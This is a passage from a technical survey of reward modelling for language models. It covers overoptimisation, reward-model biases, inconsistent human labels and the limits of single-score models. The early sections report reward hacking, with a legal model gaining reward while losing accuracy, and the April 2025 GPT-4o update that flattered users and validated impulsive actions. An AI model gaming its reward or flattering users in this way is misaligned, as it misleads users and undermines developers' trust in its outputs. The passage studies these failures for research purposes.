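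*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an immediate fall in accuracy in a model trained with GRPO to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on new questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

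### Length, jargon and flattery

Overoptimisation tends to produce familiar faults because reward models share certain biases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five of these biases: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each bias, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature without changing the rest of the content. Three people compared the two versions of each answer, and the researchers checked whether reward models agreed with the majority.

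The four reward models were all trained on the same collection of public preference data. For jargon and vagueness, their rankings differed from people's more than half the time. For formatting, they scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred that version too, and the rankings differed only about 15% of the time. A strong preference for lists is therefore not a bias if the aim is to predict these people's choices, although it could still be a fault on the quality view.

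The reward models did not favor flattery more than people did. Language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of the bias comes from the labels. When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, labellers chose that answer 54.4% of the time, and for lists they did so 65.5% of the time. A slight preference in the labels can become a large one in a reward model, especially if jargon is easier to detect than whatever made the answers better. Across the five features, a strong reward model's choices correlated with the feature at 0.36 on average, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

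Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly through improvement on jargon and vagueness. Disagreement rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists because the correction went too far. RewardBench scores hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed both the biases and the improvement.

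### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and go along with them. OpenAI said the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

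The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not checking specifically for flattery, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI decided to rely on the test results and the user feedback. It finished the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

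OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

The episode is awkward for the view that a reward is good if it produces a good model, because by most of OpenAI's measures this reward had produced one. The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so whatever behavior the reward encouraged was likely to score well in the trial. The problem showed up first in the testers' unease and then in the experience of a much larger number of users.

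### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

The usual defence against overoptimisation is to penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like early stopping. The policy ended up closer to its starting point, but its gold score at that distance was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Distance can also be a poor measure of how much a model has deteriorated. The legal model's KL divergence was still below 0.01 when its accuracy had dropped to 33%.

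Developers can also penalise a known fault directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, combines a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with a length penalty. Such penalties help only with faults the developer has already noticed. A length correction in the 2024 work on DPO did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Another approach is an ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models and uses, for example, the average or the lowest score. If one model overrates an answer by accident, the others will usually score it lower. Lambert and Calandra described ensembles as a partial remedy in 2023, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. They help least when the models share a bias. If four reward models all learned from the same data to give jargon higher scores, their average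 score will also be higher for answers that use jargon.

Collecting fresh labels on the policy's latest answers deals more directly with the problem of unfamiliar text. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting a training run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k. Going from one round to two adds about 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a later analysis that also found smaller gains from each new round. If labellers like flattery, fresh labels will also reflect that preference.

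### When the score is the verdict

Developers also use reward models without further training, to select which of several answers a user sees. They use them to select examples for training datasets as well. In both cases the score is more than a training signal, because it determines what is selected.

In the small example with three answers, the accurate model's scores were so close together that the policy learned slowly from them. This does not matter when choosing an answer, since 0.51 beats 0.50 just as 1 beats 0. The policy learned faster from the less accurate model, but that model would choose the worse answer if the policy happened to write only B and C. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, however small the gaps between its scores.

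Reward scores can also mislead when used to judge data. *Rufus-Air* used its reward model to score the chosen and rejected answers in several datasets. HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between the two, a sign that it might be the best source of prompts. During training, however, the reward model could not consistently score answers to HelpSteer3's more complicated prompts, and the final model used prompts from HH-RLHF.

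A filter with a fixed cut-off is riskier still. A developer who keeps only examples that score above 2 is comparing answers to different prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss does nothing to make those scores comparable. The filter could throw out every good answer to a hard question and keep poor answers to an easy one. GRPO avoids this problem by subtracting the average score for each prompt, so it does not matter if a reward model scores every answer to one prompt higher than every answer to another.

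## Do the labels record real preferences?

A reward score can be interpreted as a measure of quality or as a record of preferences. Both interpretations assume that a labeller who picks answer A over answer B prefers A, and that the labelling task captured this preference rather than creating it. Since the 1960s, behavioural scientists have found many cases where people's answers to questions do not reveal an existing preference.

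### Opinions made on the spot

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. The least stable question was about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. Converse concluded that fewer than one person in five had a real opinion on it, and that the rest gave more or less random answers, which researchers call non-attitudes.

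Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, used the same interviews and rejected this conclusion, arguing that a person with a real attitude can still answer differently at different times. Agreement of 13 in 20 fits both accounts. It would occur if 30% of people had firm opinions and the other 70% tossed a coin, because half of the coin-tossers would match their earlier answer by chance. It would also occur if each person leaned towards one answer and gave it 77% of the time.

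Even people who have a preference may express a different one depending on how they are asked. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. A labeller could similarly choose answer A in a comparison but give answer B the higher rating.

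Wording can have the same effect. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group was given the same options, described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. Only 22% of that group chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die.

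These findings suggest that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind. Comparing two chatbot answers is more concrete than judging national policy, but labellers also have to judge political neutrality, harm and emotional support, on which they may have no settled view.

### The same person and the same answer

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for these problems in two datasets of ratings. They chose datasets in which the same person had rated very similar items, which is rare in preference data.

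For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In each conversation, they rated up to four answers to their opening message by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see, and they had no guidelines on what makes an answer good. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 requests to a chatbot. For each request, 100 people in the United States rated how harmful a helpful answer would be, from 0 to 100.

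Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, on a scale where identical prompts score 1. They compared each person's ratings for pairs of prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

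Some of these pairs should have received different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical answers, and in the other 71 people may have liked one answer better. In PluriHarms, a language model wrote 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final set could include two of them, so similar requests may differ in harm by design. The 15-point threshold is also only about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 32% would exceed it.

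Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure is hard to reconcile with 136 out of 683, but it fits a broader count of 43,933 pairs in their appendix. Many of those pairs are probably different answers to the same opening message.

The strongest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four kinds, each with its own remedy:

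| Kind of response | Example | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve how the question is asked and interpret the label cautiously |
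| Measurement artefact: something went wrong with the task | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | An answer agreeing that leaders of insurrections are not good people, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it, using methods that can represent disagreement |

The neutral answer about West could seem balanced one day and evasive another. Ghafouri and colleagues could not think of any preference that would explain why scores for a greeting spanned the whole scale. However, participants rated several answers together, so they may have had preferences that depended on the alternatives. A plain greeting may have scored well beside poor answers and badly beside friendlier ones.

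The table doesn't show how common each kind is among labels in general, because the researchers chose all 44 cases for being inconsistent. Sorting the cases also required judgement. The researchers counted all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, partly because they thought nobody could have a stable preference about such content.

### Wording and the majority verdict

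The PluriHarms comparison used only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. On those three, a person's two scores were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In one pair, both prompts asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person scored them 100 and 0.

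Individual changes of this size do not always affect the average. On a pair of questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave the two questions scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49. On the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65. Collecting more ratings would cancel out the individual changes on the security pair but would not remove the 15-point difference on the reactor pair. Wording alone may not have caused that difference, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

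In each of the other four pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful than the other. About 8% of the time, people rated the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points. For instance, one person rated a request for a description of children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the combined verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

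inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of that person's ratings picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their ratings. Most people's average ratio was below 1. The half of participants with lower ratios, whose ratings were more consistent, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. In simulations with panels of five people, removing the less consistent half of participants reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

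The appendix gives a different count for this simulation. Using only the more consistent people changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent people changed it on 11. Seventeen is about 11% of the 150 prompts, and the two counts together are nearly 19%, so the headline figure may combine them. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts for PluriHarms, so its verdicts are easier to reverse than those in most data.

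A larger problem is that the ratio can penalise careful judgement. Someone who rates every request about guns at 90 has a ratio of 0 for that theme, while someone who does what the task asked, giving 5 to a question about gun laws and 95 to a request for help with smuggling, has a high ratio. The group with lower ratios may include people who judge by topic, which could also explain why that group is stricter. The simulation shows that the choice of labellers can change the verdict, but not that the removed half lacked real preferences.

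### Different meanings of "helpful"

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have failed an exam, and labellers choose between an answer that provides a revision timetable and one that offers sympathy. A labeller who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the timetable, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive picks the sympathy. Each labeller would make the same choice again next week, so testing them for consistency would not reveal that they interpret "helpful" differently.

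Labels from people who interpret "helpful" differently do not measure the same thing. Suppose one answer is more informative and the other is more supportive. If half the labellers take "helpful" to mean informative and half take it to mean supportive, each answer gets half the votes, and a Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of zero between their scores. It would learn the same gap for two answers that everyone found equally informative and equally supportive.

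Specialists in psychological testing call the missing property measurement invariance, which means that a question works the same way for everyone who answers it. A developer can fix this by defining the criterion or by asking about information and support separately. If the labellers agreed on what "helpful" meant but wanted different things from a chatbot, personalised reward models would make more sense. A developer may not be able to tell from the labels alone which problem they have, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing labellers and testing whether particular items work differently for different groups.

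People can agree that a quality matters and still mean different things by it. Participants in PRISM gave qualities such as factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, but these ratings don't show what each participant meant by helpfulness.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how people can be consistent individually and still disagree with each other. Participants rated how similar pairs of chatbot answers were. Their ratings were very stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. But agreement between participants was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be because each person had a steady but different idea of what counts as the same meaning.

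### Noise, inattention and easy cases

Defenders of current practice could reply that better statistical models can handle inconsistent labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that, like Siththaranjan and colleagues' categorical model, gives each answer a probability for every score level, so two peaks can represent two groups that disagree. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the general approach.

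Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are useful but argue that the four categories are still needed. A wide spread of scores could mean that labellers had no opinion, reacted to the wording or really disagreed, and a developer should respond differently in each case.

Labels from people without an opinion may be the least harmful kind of bad label for training a reward model. Suppose 80% of labellers with a real preference favour answer A, but 30% of all labels are coin tosses. A then gets 0.7 × 80% + 15% = 71% of the votes and still scores higher, though the gap in score shrinks from 1.39 to about 0.90. If every label were a coin toss, the gap would tend towards zero, which is the right result for two answers that nobody has a preference between. Random labels waste money, and a model can overfit to them if there are few labels. But they do not favour one answer, unlike a wording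 effect that pushes most labellers the same way.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, provides evidence that random variation in human labels averages out. It repeatedly split the labels into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.966 when the advertisements had no label and 0.975 when they did, where 1 is perfect. Splitting the data cannot reveal a shared bias, though, because both halves would contain it.

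A simpler explanation for the inconsistencies is that people were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases well. Li and colleagues excluded 8 of their 108 participants for failing such checks, and the other 100 gave clearly harmful requests an average rating of 92.0 and clearly harmless ones 6.6. This rules out constant carelessness but not occasional lapses. The median participant spent 65 minutes on 150 prompts and 60 other questions, or less than half a minute per prompt. Participants who misread the scale could also have given similar requests scores of 100 and 0.

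Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many preferences are stable, especially when one answer is clearly better. Even in PRISM, 80% of the pairs they compared were less than 15 points apart. Their evidence comes from ratings, while reward models usually learn from choices. A person's rating of one answer can move by 20 points without changing which of two answers they prefer.

### What repeated labels would settle

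*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so small a sample this difference could be chance. Some of the changed judgments may not have been reversals, because participants could also say that the answers were about the same.

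Larger tests of this kind could help decide between the quality view and the preference view, since both can explain why 69% of labels favour answer A. On the quality view, labellers notice a real difference with some error, so one who judges the pair twice will make the same choice 57% of the time. On the preference view, labellers have fixed but differing preferences, so each will make the same choice both times. Two different labellers would agree 57% of the time on either view, so the test needs repeated judgements by the same person.

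Having labellers judge each pair twice would not distinguish weak preferences from missing ones. Their two judgements would agree 68% of the time if they picked their favoured answer 80% of the time on every pair, but also if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. A third judgement would not help, because all three would match 52% of the time in either case. With four judgements, 15% of pairs would split two-two in the first case, compared with 24% in the second.

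When labellers repeat a comparison, they will look more consistent than they are if they remember their first choice, and less consistent than they are if they have changed their minds for good reasons. Changing the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions would test for effects that a plain repeat would miss. Repeating the comparison would not reveal a flaw in an answer if the labeller overlooks it every time.

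Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They did not train a reward model on filtered labels, so it remains unknown whether removing inconsistent labellers would improve the model's scores or only make them reflect fewer people's views. Testing this would require training one reward model on all the labels and another on the filtered ones, then comparing how well each predicts the choices people repeat when asked again.

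## Can one number represent what people prefer?

Even if every labeller had firm preferences, a reward model would represent them with one number per answer. The Bradley-Terry model limits what that number can mean, and some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores.

### Adding a constant

Take a reward model r and add some number c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. The number can be different for each prompt. For any two answers A and B to the same prompt, the new gap is

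(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The predicted chance that A beats B is σ of this gap, so it stays the same too.

The zero level is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out. A score of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore don't show which answer is better. Adding 10 to every score on the second prompt would turn the 3 into a 13 without changing any prediction. For the same reason, a score of zero doesn't mean that an answer is neutral, and a negative score doesn't mean that it is bad. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that an NVIDIA reward model's scores on one benchmark ranged from −33.50 to 2.654.

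The gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. Doubling every score would turn a gap of 0.8 into 1.6 and raise that prediction from 69% to 83%. But the gap doesn't measure how much better the answer is. If 95% of labellers prefer the version of an answer without an obvious typo, the gap is about 2.9. If only 60% prefer the version with the correct drug dose, because the wrong dose is hard to spot, the gap is about 0.4.

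### Centring and normalising

Training code often shifts or rescales the scores. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted the scores of InstructGPT's reward model so that answers written by labellers scored 0 on average. This shift adds the same constant to the scores for every prompt, so it keeps them in a convenient range but doesn't make them comparable across prompts.

Other methods use a separate baseline for each prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt from the policy and subtracted the average of the other three scores from each answer's score. Scores of 7, 6, 6 and 5 become 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. Any constant c(x) added to all the scores for a prompt x cancels, as it does in GRPO.

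Centring the scores and dividing them by their standard deviation doesn't change the order of the answers, so if a reward model wrongly scores the longest answer highest, that answer stays highest. Centring also removes information about whether the whole group was good, so four terrible answers can produce the same training signal as four excellent ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do scores of 1, 2 and 3.

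Comparison training does not fix the level of the scores on each prompt, but the levels are not necessarily random. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an error that lowers a score on one prompt tends to lower scores on others. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether the levels are useful. It took 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and had reward models select the top 30% of all the answers pooled together. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83. Six reward models selected answers averaging 3.20 to 3.33.

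The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This kept the order of answers within each prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on comparisons, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their scores had contained useful information about which prompts had better answers, even though their training did not require this.

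That information is too unreliable for a fixed cut-off. For each of six models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30% of answers in one half of a dataset. For five of the models, the same cut-off kept 26 to 35% of answers in the other half, but 46 to 60% in a related dataset. In the related dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the models' scores and almost none of the variation in people's ratings.

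Training on ratings can directly set the level of a model's scores for each prompt, because the loss penalises a model whose average score on a prompt differs from the average rating. In a matched experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, including the prompt averages in training raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.12 points. The version trained without them ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% compared with 75.3%), so a benchmark that only makes such comparisons would have favoured the model that selected lower-rated answers. A preliminary test found no improvement in a policy trained on the better-selected data.

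### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose a third of people rank three answers A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A score that followed these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

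Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use this example, known as the Condorcet paradox. They proved that, without ties, scores can follow every majority if and only if there is no such cycle. In a simulation, about 6% of random mixes of the six possible rankings of three answers contained a cycle. If people rank answers partly at random and no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than another, as the paper assumes, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain when there are many answers. But one cycle among hundreds of similar answers would matter much less than a cycle among the few that a policy is likely to write.

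Following the majorities is an easier requirement than predicting the actual percentages. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the condition for predicting them exactly. It uses log-odds, which for a pair A and B are

ℓ(A, B) = log( P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) )

In the Bradley-Terry model, ℓ(A, B) is simply r(A) − r(B). Going round any cycle of answers, the scores cancel:

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

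Conversely, if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle, we can give one answer a score of 0 and find each other answer's score by adding log-odds along any chain of comparisons that links the two, because every such chain gives the same total.

This condition can fail even when no majorities conflict. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, both log-odds are about 0.41. The log-odds for A against C must then be about 0.81, so about 69% of people must prefer A to C. If the real figure is 60% or 90%, no Bradley-Terry scores fit exactly.

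### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing tested this condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each chatbot as one item. Xing removed ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes covering 32 chatbots and 74 pairs. Xing then split the log-odds into a part that one score per chatbot can reproduce and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% from chance alone and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of simulations.

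Votes therefore do seem to depart from what a single score per chatbot would predict, but only slightly. After correcting for chance, Xing estimates that using one score per chatbot loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the 1 bit in a fair coin toss. The evidence for this departure is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

This analysis doesn't test a reward model directly, because it scored whole chatbots and a reward model scores individual answers. Each chatbot's record combines votes from many people on many prompts, and Xing notes that pooling votes can itself create cycles. The excess was largest on coding prompts and absent on mathematical ones, but each subject had too few votes for a firm conclusion.

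One person's choices seem to rarely form cycles. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 participants compared ways of dividing a budget, and 69 of them made no circular choices within any group of options. Budgets are easier to compare than long chatbot answers, so the study may understate how often labellers contradict themselves.

### Close answers and hidden differences

Xing mainly argues that scores can be wrong even when everyone would agree on the best answer after careful thought. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers usually choose the better answer in every pair, but some differences are easier to notice than others. The log-odds of choosing the better answer are e for A against B, e for A against C, and 5e for B against C, where e is a small positive number.

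If labellers see each pair equally often, Bradley-Terry training makes each answer's total predicted wins match its actual wins. When the log-odds are small, this is nearly the same as matching the sums of the log-odds. With C's score set to 0, the conditions for A and B are

(r(A) − r(B)) + r(A) = e + e, or 2r(A) − r(B) = 2e

(r(B) − r(A)) + r(B) = −e + 5e, or 2r(B) − r(A) = 4e

The solution is r(A) = 8e/3 and r(B) = 10e/3. The reward model ranks B first, although A is the best answer and wins both of its comparisons.

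The same thing happens with larger differences. With e at 0.4, solving the exact equations gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11:

| Comparison | True difference | Labellers who prefer the first | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A or C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B or C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

B comes first because it wins so often against C. This is the Borda count again, but here the problem can arise even when people want the same things. For example, B and C could be short answers with almost the same wording, so that a mistake in C stands out, while A is long and technical and takes effort to compare with either.

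Xing describes each choice with the formula

ℓ(A, B) = d + a × (R(A) − R(B))

R is the value a labeller would give an answer after considering everything relevant. The number a measures attention, meaning how strongly the difference in R between two answers affects the choice, and d is a tendency to pick one answer for other reasons, such as its position or formatting. If a is the same for every pair and d is zero, Bradley-Terry scores are correct apart from their scale. In the example, a is 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C.

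Two answers can therefore split the vote either because they are equally good or because labellers can't see the difference between them. A true difference of 2 with attention of 0.2 gives the same log-odds, 0.4, as a true difference of 0.2 with attention of 2, so labellers prefer the better answer 60% of the time in both cases. Collecting a million more labels would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not show which case it was. A larger reward model would not help either, because it would learn from the same percentages.

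Even if developers knew how attentive labellers had been, they would need more labels when attention was low. Xing proved that when differences are hard to notice, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows with 1/a², where a is the labellers' level of attention. Halving attention therefore requires about four times as many labels, and with no attention, no number of labels is enough.

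When more votes would not help, a different kind of evidence still can. The Skywork annotators' labels improved when they could use search engines and run code, probably because they noticed errors they would otherwise have missed. Xing also suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their response times gave a little information about the size of the difference, which their choices barely indicated at all. Response times may not help with hidden errors in text, since a labeller who never notices an error could choose just as quickly as one who sees an obvious difference.

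### Merging helpfulness, accuracy and safety

One number also doesn't show why an answer did well. Suppose people rate answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. One answer gets 4, 4 and 1, and another gets 3, 3 and 3, so both total 9. A developer who wants to reject answers rated below 2 for safety can't identify them from the total.

Adding the scores also means that one extra point for helpfulness makes up for one point lost on safety. Giving safety twice the weight would change the totals to 10 and 12. When a reward model learns from overall preferences, nobody chooses these weights explicitly. They depend on what labellers cared about and which answers they compared. In Zhao's example, a labeller prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that leaves out an important warning. That choice doesn't show how much the labeller values caution, how much they value brevity,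 or which of two longer answers they would prefer. The weights can also work poorly on new prompts, as they did in Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak tests.

A weighted sum of the criteria ranks answers correctly if labellers trade the criteria against each other at fixed rates, but it may not if they prefer whichever answer wins on more criteria. *ELSPR* (2025), a study of language models used as judges, considers answers judged on rigour, vividness and richness. Suppose the order is A, B, C for rigour, B, C, A for vividness, and C, A, B for richness. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria. This is the same cycle as before, with criteria in place of groups of people, so even one careful judge could produce it.

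### Several scores, or a range of scores

A reward model can give a separate score for each criterion. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model to predict ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and another to predict helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, the five-score version was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the helpfulness-only version. The five-score version did slightly better on difficult chat questions and slightly worse on everything else.

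Separate scores for each criterion are useful mainly for showing what is wrong with an answer or for setting a minimum on one criterion. Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward, so someone still has to choose weights, such as how much correctness counts relative to brevity, though separate scores let them do this openly and change the weights later.

Both versions learned from ratings between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, so their scores had the same meaning across prompts. But ratings are coarser than comparisons. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Training on helpfulness ratings first and comparisons second raised accuracy to 93.7%, and a further adjustment raised it to 94.1%. This final model produced the scores between −33.50 and 2.654, so the later training had not preserved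 the 0-to-4 scale.

A reward model can also assign a probability to each score in a range instead of giving a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses scores from 1 to 9 and bases their probabilities on those a language model already assigns to the digits. Its training method improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training on the same base model.

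The researchers then added labels marking answers as good, normal or bad, to tie the scores to absolute quality. The labels came mostly from AI, with some manual correction. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2%, but the effects on accuracy were mixed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the labels raised accuracy on the correctness part of PPE from 66.1% to 67.3% and lowered it on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%.

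Probabilities over scores can even represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7. If each answer's score is drawn independently, A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. But all three have an average score of 5. The model in this study used the average as its reward, so a policy trained on it would get the same reward for all three answers.

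### Comparing answers without scoring them

A pairwise preference model reads a prompt and two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer. It doesn't have to score either answer on its own, so it can represent any pattern of preferences, including a cycle.

When no single score can represent people's preferences, a policy can't be trained to maximise one, so *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turns training into a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each is trained to produce the answer that the preference model favours. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing only its own strategy. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, this equilibrium amounts to the maximal lottery that Maura-Rivero and colleagues proposed.

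In the example with three equal groups, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Any fixed choice would lose to another answer by two to one, while the mixture wins half the time against any alternative. But if a fourth answer narrowly beats all three, the policy always gives the fourth, even though the other three still form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, without ties, the policy settles on a single answer if and only if a majority prefers that answer to each of the others.

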